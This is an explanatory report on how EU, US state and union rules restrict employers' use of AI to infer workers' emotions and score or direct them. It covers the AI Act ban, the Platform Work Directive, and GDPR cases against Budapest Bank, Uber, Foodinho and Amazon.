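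## Laws that ban inferring workers' emotions

Two European Union laws restrict the use of software to infer how workers feel. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to nearly every workplace, but its ban on emotion inference mainly concerns voices, faces and bodies. The Platform Work Directive also protects what workers write, but it applies only to labour platforms such as Uber. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. The directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and most are late in doing so.

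### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using it, so a vendor and an employer could both break it.

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Under the Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions: a company sells, supplies or uses it; it infers emotions; it does so in a workplace or educational institution; and its purpose is not medical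 or safety-related.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly to include warehouses, shops, cars and video calls. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, so a self-employed driver in her own car has the same protection as a call-centre agent.

The term "emotion" is broad. Detecting an "angry attitude" counts as inferring an emotion, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling its product an attitude detector. But physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, and simple observations don't count as inferences. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, as long as the software isn't used to infer that they are happy.

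This distinction is hard to apply to Tomas's flat voice. The ban would cover software that reports that he is bored but not software that reports that he is tired, even if both analysed the same recording in the same way. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the line between emotion and fatigue as thin and adds that the Act doesn't make clear whether a mood counts as an emotion.

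The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €35 million, and one with a turnover of €10 billion up to €700 million.

### The reasons for the ban

The European Commission's *Recital 44*, one of the opening paragraphs that explain an EU law and help courts interpret it, gives the reasons for this ban. People express emotions differently depending on their culture and situation, and even one person does so inconsistently, so software that infers emotions has "limited reliability". It can lead to discrimination and intrude on people's privacy, and workers are badly placed to object because their employer has power over them.

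The evidence on voice software supports these doubts about reliability. But unreliability can't be the only reason for the ban, because the Act lets companies use equally unreliable software on their customers. A customer who dislikes it can usually go elsewhere, while Tomas would have to give up his wages. So there would still be a case for the ban if the software became more accurate.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data-protection authorities called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The final law bans it only at work and in education.

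The guidelines also interpret the two exceptions narrowly. Software used for therapy must be a medical device with the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. The medical exception also allows software that assists employees with autism or makes work more accessible to blind or deaf people. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to catch thieves. An employer could measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but could not then use the data to assess that person's performance.

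### A tone score for a call-centre agent

Suppose Tomas's call centre is in the EU, and its software uses the sound of his voice to score how warm or irritated he is. If the score affects his bonus, his case closely resembles the clearest example in the guidelines, a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by voice. The employer could still use software that alerts him when he talks too fast or interrupts, because detecting those things doesn't require inferring his feelings.

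The answer is less certain if the employer uses the score only for training. The guidelines allow this if the results don't go to human resources and can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion. The Act contains no such exception. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a labour-law commentary, lists only the medical and safety exceptions.

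The training exception makes some sense given the law's purpose, because a score that nobody else can see gives the employer little extra power. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a court could reasonably refuse to add a third exception to a list of two. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also describes the guidelines as non-binding and adds that each case needs its own assessment.

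Many coaching products, including Cogito's, would probably not qualify, because the supervisors who see the scores often also help decide on raises or discipline. The safest version would show the result only to Tomas and then delete it.

A more technical dispute over what counts as biometric data could weaken the whole ban. The processed sound of a voice meets the AI Act's definition. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Software can measure the pitch of Tomas's voice without being able to recognise him by it, so his pitch may be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

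The Commission uses the AI Act's definition of biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under one of the Act's recitals, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, whose definition covers only data that can identify a person and would exclude many emotion systems from the ban. The Commission's interpretation seems more convincing. The Act's examples of relevant data include facial expressions and characteristics of a person's voice, and a ban limited to systems that can identify people would not cover much of what it was meant to stop.

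### Sentiment in the agent's messages

Suppose Tomas answers customers by text chat, and a language model reads his messages and labels him impatient. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover this, because inferring emotion from written text does not rely on biometric data. The guidelines do class the way someone types as biometric, so the employer may not infer impatience from how hard or fast Tomas hits the keys.

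A court could still apply the ban to text if it relied on the literal wording of Article 5(1)(f), which does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the biometric condition from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", and argued that the two rules should have a similar scope. Recital 44 supports the Commission's reading, since it describes the risks of inferring emotions from biometric data.

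The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. A model that analyses text can misjudge people too, and Tomas's employer has just as much power over him when he types. Policing every such program might have been impractical, but that argument does not appear in the recital.

Phone transcripts are a harder case, and the guidelines include no example of one. Speech recognition processes Tomas's voice, but the language model that rates his patience may receive only the words. The rating is then probably outside the ban, although one could argue that the ban applies because the system as a whole starts with his voice. If the rating is outside the ban, a call centre could replace an illegal score based on tone with a legal one based on the transcript of the same call. This matters more as language models get better at judging transcripts.

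The EU AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, so a country could extend the ban to inferring workers' emotions from text.

### The customer's voice on the same call

The guidelines allow a call centre to track customers' anger or impatience by voice, for example to help staff cope with them. The software must not also track employees' emotions, which takes some care when both people are on the same line. If the phone system records each side separately, the software can ignore the employee's side. With a single mixed recording, it first has to work out who is speaking, and a mistake could lead it to analyse the employee.

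Mistakes of this kind would not automatically make the system illegal. The guidelines discuss software that monitors a football stadium for aggression and also captures the security staff. It falls outside the ban because the staff are not its target, but its operator must use safeguards and make sure the staff don't suffer as a result. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the guidance on mixed systems superficial.

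An employer could also judge agents by their customers' emotions. If it ranks agents by how angry customers are at the end of a call, it isn't inferring the agents' emotions, so the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply. Such a ranking would be much easier to defend under the ban than a score based on the agent's own tone, but it could be just as unfair. An agent could lose a bonus because customers were furious about a price rise.

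### A chatbot that listens for burnout

The guidelines would prohibit an employer, even a well-meaning one, from offering a voice chatbot that talks with staff about their week and flags signs of burnout in their speech. They state that the medical exception does not cover systems for detecting burnout or depression at work, or general monitoring of stress. They also rule out digital assistants that measure employees' anxiety or boredom, unless stress or lost concentration would create a specific danger.

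The guidelines name detecting burnout as an example of emotion recognition, so a vendor would be taking a large risk by relying on the argument that burnout is a health problem rather than an emotion. The argument does have some basis, because the guidelines also state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, and they don't explain why burnout is different.

The chatbot could simply ask Tomas how he is. If he types that he can't cope any more, the AI Act's ban would probably not apply, because the software would not have used his voice to detect this. Some workers might prefer being asked. But Tomas would need to know who reads his reply, and the ban would not stop his manager from reading it.

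Voice assistants that respond to emotion without labelling it are a newer problem. A speech model might answer more gently when a worker's voice shakes, without ever producing the word "upset". The guidelines don't discuss this case. The Future of Privacy Forum considers a related case, a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions, and finds it unclear whether the ban covers such a secondary function. An employer could reduce the risk by having the assistant work only from a transcript, but this would make it less responsive.

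### Predicting that someone will quit

Software might also try to infer a worker's intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyzes an employee's face during video calls and predicts that the employee is about to resign. The Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions.

The guidelines, however, state that the ban covers "emotions or intentions". The Dutch data-protection authority agrees, and the privacy group EPIC (2024) described the ban the same way in comments to that authority. Recital 44 mentions intentions in its sentence about discrimination, although the Future of Privacy Forum also claims that it does not. The later sentence that sets out what to prohibit refers only to a person's "emotional state", so each side can cite the recital.

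An employer would be unwise to rely on the narrower interpretation, since the Commission has rejected it. The ban doesn't cover predicting resignations from emails or attendance records, because that doesn't use biometric data.

### Enforcement so far

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the bans began on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after they took effect. It is unclear whether any authority has used Article 5(1)(f) since then. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis doesn't mention any fine under it, or any vendor withdrawing or changing a product because of it. The closest case it discusses is a 2022 decision about Budapest Bank, based on data-protection law.

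Four months is a short time for an investigation, so a lack of public cases would not mean that employers are complying. Workers may not know that software is analysing their voices, which makes it hard for them to complain. Vendors could also have switched off features for European clients without announcing it.

Systems the ban doesn't cover may still have to follow the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI. These rules apply to emotion recognition based on biometric data, such as the software that analyses customers' voices. Separate high-risk rules cover AI for managing workers, which would probably include a text-based score that an employer uses to evaluate Tomas. The duties include managing risks, keeping records and having people oversee the system.

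The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like these. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Until the high-risk rules apply, an employer that replaces a tone score with a transcript score could avoid both the ban and the high-risk duties, but not data-protection law.

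The Act's transparency rules started on time, in August 2026, and include a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. A customer may therefore have a right to know about the software on a call before the high-risk rules give Tomas any protection from a transcript score.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive extends protection to text for people who work through labour platforms. Article 7 bars these platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026). The ban applies whether the data come from a voice, a face or a message.

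Article 7 also protects private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. Platforms can't avoid these limits by getting workers to consent, because a courier who needs the app for her income can't freely refuse. They cover self-employed people as well as employees.

| System | AI Act, as the guidelines interpret it | Article 7, for platform workers |
|---|---|---|
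| Score for the worker's tone of voice | Banned, except for personal training | Banned, with no training exception |
| Sentiment score from the worker's messages | Outside the ban | Banned |
| Detection of a customer's anger by voice | Allowed if staff are not tracked | Not covered, because the data concern the customer |
| Chatbot that flags a worker's burnout from speech | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions | Banned |

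Article 7 is harder to apply to conversational assistants. If a driver tells her platform's assistant that she is exhausted and frightened about money, the assistant has to process that message to answer it, and a very strict interpretation might forbid even a sympathetic reply. Courts seem more likely to focus on whether the message reaches a system that monitors drivers or affects decisions about them. A platform could make its legal position much safer by keeping these conversations away from the software that sets pay and distributes trips.

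The ban on emotional data also does not cover information about a worker's financial needs, even when that information could affect pay. If Leila says only that her rent is due on Monday, Article 7's rule on emotional state would not stop the platform from using that fact to guess the lowest fare she would accept, although other data-protection rules might.

The directive also allows only humans to decide to suspend or fire workers (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a human review significant ones.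 Platforms have two weeks to answer a request for review.

A chatbot could still tell Leila that her account is suspended and collect her objections, but a person would have to make the decision, and she would have to get another answer if she asked for a review. This protects her more than a general duty to oversee the software. The protection will depend on how much time reviewers get, since someone who approves hundreds of suspensions a day can't examine each one properly. The directive therefore also requires platforms to employ enough trained people with the authority to overrule the software.

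### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed it. Haász names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed the same countries except Lithuania.

Of the other 23 countries, about ten had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws that give platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska writes that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

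The delay affects many of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU. A worker generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company until her country passes a law implementing it. A courier in Berlin whose platform scores the mood of her messages would therefore have to use data-protection law or existing German law, while a courier in Milan can use the new rules.

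The Commission can take governments that are late putting a directive into national law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive that protects whistle-blowers. Fines put some pressure on governments, but the money doesn't go to the workers who went without protection in the meantime.

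## Data-protection cases and transparency laws: what they changed

The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018 and, unlike the newer bans on inferring workers' emotions, has already led to fines and court orders over systems that score or direct workers. It lets people see the data a company holds about them and object to some uses of it. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a job. The size of a fine matters less to workers than whether the system changed afterwards.

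### Emotion analysis at Budapest Bank

Every night, software at Budapest Bank in Hungary analysed all new recordings of customer service calls. It searched for keywords and guessed the customer's emotional state, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a case summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the software also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech.

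The system assessed the emotional state of both the caller and the bank employee who answered, according to the *Annual report 2023* of NAIH, Hungary's data-protection authority. The bank had introduced it in May 2017 to prevent complaints, shorten calls and reduce mistakes in transactions, among other aims. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* adds that the bank used the results to rate the quality of employees' work.

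The bank did not tell customers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank explained that a notice would have made the introduction to each call too long. This is a weak excuse, since a sentence about emotion analysis would take a few seconds.

Under the GDPR, a company that plans risky processing must first write an impact assessment, which identifies the risks and explains how the company will reduce them. The bank concluded in its assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights, but it gave no effective way to reduce that risk. It listed safeguards, such as informing customers, but did not put them into practice. NAIH also criticised the software for predicting emotions poorly, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR*. NAIH considered such analysis acceptable only in rare situations,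 such as some kinds of patient treatment.

In February 2022 NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the recordings. The bank could continue other analysis, such as the keyword search, if it complied with the GDPR. The decision therefore doesn't stop employers from using AI to analyse calls.

The Metropolitan Court of Budapest dismissed the bank's case in full on 9 March 2023, and the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, declined to review the judgment. By then Budapest Bank had merged into MKB Bank, seven weeks after NAIH's decision. NAIH's account does not describe any inspection of the call centre after the court rulings, so we do not know whether the bank stopped analysing emotions as required.

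The case may have had more effect on other companies. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) reports that the fine was still the country's largest under the GDPR in May 2026. It was nearly four times the 67 million forints that NAIH imposed in data-protection fines in all of 2025. In 2025 NAIH also reviewed how banks use AI, including how they check their models' accuracy. The fine is a clear warning to any Hungarian bank considering emotion software, although nobody has counted how many banks decided against buying it.

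### A separate test for employees

Budapest Bank relied on legitimate interest under the GDPR, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate reason and needs the data for that purpose, and if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The bank combined several purposes in one assessment, including keeping customers and making its staff more efficient.

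NAIH told the bank to weigh its interests separately for employees and to take into account their dependence on their employer. The bank also had to limit its use of their data to what each purpose required, introduce internal safeguards, and tell employees the criteria for assessing them and the possible consequences.

If Tomas's employer wants to find customers who need a call back, it might be able to justify searching the customers' side of calls for the word "complaint". It couldn't justify scoring Tomas's patience for that purpose, because it doesn't need his score to call a customer back. If it wants to use the recording to train him, it has to show why it needs his voice data for training and what will stop the result from affecting his bonus.

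This could matter a great deal for conversational agents because one agent can answer questions about leave, coach staff and report problems to managers. An employer can't justify all of these uses by pointing to the most useful one.

According to CMS, NAIH hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify this kind of analysis. But employees who depend on their wages can rarely refuse freely, so asking for their consent would not solve the problem.

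### Human review at Uber and Ola

NAIH did not establish that Budapest Bank's system fell under Article 22's rules on automated decisions. Those rules were central to three linked cases that drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola won at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023.

Uber deactivated drivers whom it accused of fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to give their side. Uber argued that people had made the decisions, saying that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

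The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The barrister Turner (2023) notes that this finding overturned the lower court's view and meant that the decisions were "solely automated". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

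A company that wants to prove its reviews are real could publish how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation. A rate near zero would be suspicious, but it could also mean the software is very accurate. To find out whether reviewers are really checking the cases, the company could secretly add some it knows are false alarms and see whether reviewers reject them.

The judgments covered more than dismissals. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court also treated other decisions as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers had asked for their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that these scores and profiles helped to determine work and pay. (The headline is wrong, because the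 cases were about data, not employment status.) Metikoš's legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) notes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information.

Uber had to tell the deactivated drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each one had. This would help them challenge the accusation, but it did not restore their accounts or require Uber to redesign its fraud software.

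Uber did not fully comply even with this limited order. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that it had failed to give two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, the required explanation. The drivers' union, ADCU, said in its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent more information about the human review but almost nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber had also argued again that the decision was not automated. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports that a third driver had received a sufficient explanation.

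By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, and the amount was growing by €4,000 a day with no upper limit. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, gives the same figures. A daily penalty is probably a better way to obtain an explanation than a single fine, because it grows until the company complies. But Uber could end the penalties by giving the two drivers an explanation and still use the same software on every other driver.

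Ola closed its British business in 2024 to concentrate on India, so its drivers in Britain no longer had a system to improve.

### From access requests to a collective claim

The right of access has been more useful to drivers when they have combined their records. Binns and colleagues' audit of Uber's pay in Britain depended on data that drivers had requested, and a campaign group has now taken similar data to court.

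In 2026 the Dutch foundation WIE International brought a collective action against Uber for drivers in seven European countries, including the Netherlands, France and the UK. The action covers drivers who have completed at least one trip since December 2020. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its claim, the foundation accuses Uber of using fully automated decisions to set pay and assign trips. It also accuses Uber of training its algorithms on drivers' data without a valid legal basis, and of sending their data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. The Dutch data-protection authority had already fined Uber €290 million in 2024 over such transfers.

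The consultancy Oxera prepared a preliminary estimate of lost earnings for the foundation. In its Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour because of the automated decisions, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less, losing an average of £5,337.

Experts working for one side produced these figures. More than half of the Dutch drivers did not lose money, and it is unclear from the extract whether any of them gained. Drivers who asked for their data may also differ from those who didn't. Still, a court can now examine an estimate of what the system cost drivers, which would have been impossible without their records.

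If the claim succeeds, it could change much more than the 2023 rulings did. The foundation wants Uber to stop the disputed decisions, destroy the data it used for its pricing and matching models, and pay compensation.

### Two fines for Foodinho

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, is the clearest test of whether a first decision led to lasting change, because the same authority investigated it again.

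Foodinho gave its riders an "excellence score" based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Riders with higher scores could book work slots earlier, so a low score could leave a rider with little choice of hours. In June 2021 the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €2.6 million. It found that Foodinho had not explained the system properly to about 19,000 riders, had not checked that its results were accurate and fair, and had not given riders a way to reach a person and contest a decision. The Garante ordered the company to correct these failings. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's supreme court sent the case back in 2023.

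Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a collision during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Foodinho then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened another investigation, and in November 2024 it fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

It again found automated decisions about work made without the required human intervention. It also found that the app had shared riders' locations with other companies, even when the riders weren't working. The new order banned the use of facial recognition to check riders' identities and required the company to rewrite its standard deactivation messages.

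The Garante found the same basic problem at Foodinho three years after its first decision, by which time the number of riders had nearly doubled. The company may have made some improvements in between. An order to add human review evidently needs a follow-up inspection, which shouldn't have to wait until a rider dies.

### Amazon's scanner data in France

The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, examined individual measurements. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. It objected to three indicators that the company calculated from workers' handheld scanners:

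| Indicator | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | A scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner was inactive for one to ten minutes |

Amazon argued that it needed such data to manage safety, quality and efficiency. The CNIL accepted that a warehouse needs some real-time information, for example to help a worker who has a problem. But it considered these indicators too intrusive, because workers might have to justify even very short breaks. It also objected to the company keeping detailed data and statistics on every worker for 31 days.

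This approach differs from that in the Uber case. The CNIL thought Amazon should not have been measuring a warehouse worker's three-minute trip to the toilet in this way at all, whereas an explanation would only have let her know why the trip appeared in her record.

Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It also said it would switch off the "Stow Machine Gun" indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to thirty. These specific software changes are more useful to workers than a general promise of transparency, but they come from the company's own statement, and a longer threshold for one alert doesn't stop the scanner from collecting the underlying data.

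### What one worker's file can't show

Workers can use their right of access only if they know there is something to ask for. If Tomas thinks his employer records calls only for training, he has no reason to request his tone scores. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that drivers, too, often can't see enough of a platform's data processing to know what information to request.

Someone also has to pay for the case, and a worker who has just lost her income is in a poor position to start a lawsuit that could take years. Even with support from ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, the Amsterdam drivers had to return to court after winning their appeal. CMS considers court cases less important than fines in Hungary, and suggests that cost, long proceedings, unsettled case law and low visibility may explain this.

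Even a complete answer can be hard to interpret. Suppose Tomas receives a spreadsheet with 700 calls and a "warmth" score for each. He can listen to a few recordings and dispute the obvious mistakes, but without the thresholds and weights he can't tell which scores cost him his bonus.

Ines, whose accent triggers extra false flags, would find many wrong flags in her own file, but she would need other workers' files to discover that people with her accent get more of them. Privacy law normally stops her from requesting those files. She could pool records with colleagues who agree to share them, as the Uber drivers did, or rely on an independent audit.

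A human reviewer who sees only Ines's score may confirm that it is below 85 without noticing that it is biased. Reviewers need the recording, the software's error rates, and permission to disagree with the score.

### Trade secrets and cost

Employers have a serious argument for keeping some details private. If Uber tells drivers that six cancelled trips in an evening trigger a fraud check, dishonest drivers will stop at five to avoid it. Competitors could also copy a pricing formula that took years to develop.

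The Amsterdam appeal court rejected this as a reason to withhold the explanation entirely. Requiring disclosure of the main factors and their approximate weights seems a reasonable compromise, because a driver needs to know that the accusation concerned cancelled trips but doesn't need the source code.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about a credit score by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a formula alone is not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it can no longer settle the question itself and must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

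The burden on employers is a better argument against some duties than others. A small employer may struggle to document every function of software it bought from a large vendor, and could reasonably expect the vendor to supply that information. But writing down what a score measures, and whether it affects pay, should take little work for any employer that understands its own system. An employer that doesn't understand its system has a good reason not to use the score.

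### New York City's weak audit rules

New York City has tried audits as an alternative to individual requests. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio, but sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover disability or accent, so it could miss the bias against Ines.

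*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer can make that decision without telling anyone. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that has nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

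Enforcement has relied heavily on complaints, which works poorly when applicants can't see the software. In an audit published in December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that New York City had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

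A stronger law would require every employer above a certain size to declare either that it uses such tools or that it does not. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the declarations. The law would also need to cover pay, discipline and monitoring, since New York's audit rule leaves out most of what happens to workers after they are hired.

### California and other states

The rules for American employers vary by state and type of decision. Several require notice, but fewer give workers a way to challenge a result.

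| State rule | What employers must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New York's electronic monitoring law, since 2022 | Tell new employees in writing if they monitor phone, email or internet use | Workers get no right to see or challenge the results |
| California's warehouse quota law, since 2022 | Explain quotas in writing and, in some cases, give workers their own speed data | It covers only larger warehouse employers |
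| Illinois's biometric privacy law, since 2008 | Get written consent before collecting voiceprints, fingerprints or face scans | It may not cover tone analysis that can't identify the speaker |
| Illinois's rules on AI in employment, since January 2026 | Tell workers when AI influences decisions such as promotion or dismissal, and avoid discriminatory effects | Employers don't have to commission an independent audit |

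In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the warehouse law for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers, so the dispute depended largely on the definition of a quota. A target that moves with colleagues' speed is harder for workers to plan for than a fixed one, so it needs more explanation.

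California has also adopted broader rules on automated decisions under its privacy law. Larger businesses that already use such systems for important decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover hiring, pay, the assignment of work, promotion and dismissal, and they protect independent contractors as well as employees. A business must explain the system before using it and tell workers who ask how it affected them. It must generally let workers opt out, with exceptions such as when they can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

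Separate civil-rights rules have applied in California since October 2025. They clarify that existing discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Under the rules, software that analyses a person's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate against people with disabilities.

State legislators wanted to go further with SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice requirements would burden businesses that used harmless tools. That criticism had some merit, since workers could overlook important notices if employers had to announce every scheduling program. It was a weaker objection to requiring a person to make decisions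 about dismissal.

NYU's *Legal Risks of Using AI Voice Analytics for Customer Service* gives an example of what such laws might cover. In it, voice software wrongly rates an employee as too loud or aggressive because of background noise or poor equipment, and the employee loses a promotion without anyone listening to the calls. Under California's new privacy rules, the employer would have to explain the system and offer an opt-out or an appeal, unless another exception applied.

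The rules would not apply in the same way if a manager had made the decision with the software's help. But the manager must know how to interpret the score, have the authority to reject it, and consider it alongside other relevant information, so just clicking "approve" would not be enough. If a tone score is disputed, the most obvious step is to listen to the calls, which might also be the cheapest way for the employer to avoid the extra duties.

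## Union contracts, works councils and public pressure

A union contract can set out in advance what happens when a worker disputes an automated score, so that the worker doesn't need a court to decide it. Unions usually bargain over several stages of monitoring. The employer may have to give notice or negotiate before introducing a tool. Once the tool is in use, the contract may limit what data it collects or stop managers from disciplining anyone because of an automated score. Workers may also get the right to see and correct their data and to dispute decisions based on it.

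### What call-centre contracts require

American telecoms workers were bargaining over call monitoring decades before vendors offered software to measure empathy. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) describes clauses from several unnamed call-centre employers. At one, the union negotiated protections after the company began recording calls and screens in the 1980s. By 2012 these had grown into a detailed letter of agreement, which is the source of the first four clauses below. The fifth comes from another employer. The last column describes what could happen if the employer brought in software that scores every call.

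| Limit | Clause | How new software could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Managers tell agents about individual monitoring on the day it happens, and agents choose whether the supervisor listens electronically or sits beside them | A notice that arrives every day tells agents nothing |
| Feedback | Agents get feedback by the end of the day | The employer may count an automatic message as feedback |
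| Recording | Recording appears on the agent's schedule and lasts no more than four hours | A live transcript may not count as a recording |
| Control of the record | Agents can delete recorded calls, or save them for a short time for training | The score may outlive the recording |
| Cap | Only eight monitored calls a month can lead to discipline | The employer may argue that a program's score isn't monitoring |

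The 2012 letter also restricts punishment: "No employee shall be disciplined as a result of monitoring". The exceptions for gross abuse of customers, fraud and breaches of privacy are easy to defend. A fourth, for cases where coaching hasn't helped, is much wider. The manager has to try coaching first, but could coach an agent twice, hear no improvement and start disciplinary action.

Workers enforce these clauses through grievances, formal complaints that the union raises with management and can eventually take to an outside arbitrator. One union steward told O'Brady and Doellgast about an agent whose company had put her on a final warning for a year because it thought she hadn't made a customer "a quality offer". The steward demanded copies of her training and coaching records and challenged the company to show that it had ever coached her on that kind of call. The dispute was still unresolved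 when the steward was interviewed.

A steward also sees many workers' cases, which can help reveal bias that doesn't show in one worker's file. Salaam reports that workers of colour have complained to the union about discriminatory empathy ratings, and that the systems don't recognise certain pronunciations. A steward who had handled twenty complaints like Ines's might notice that most came from people with the same accent.

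### Old clauses and new tools

Tomas takes about 700 calls a month, so under the eight-call cap his manager could use roughly 1% of them for discipline. If software scores all 700, the company might claim that nobody "monitored" the other 692. A contract that defines monitoring as any assessment of a call, by a person or a program, would rule out that claim.

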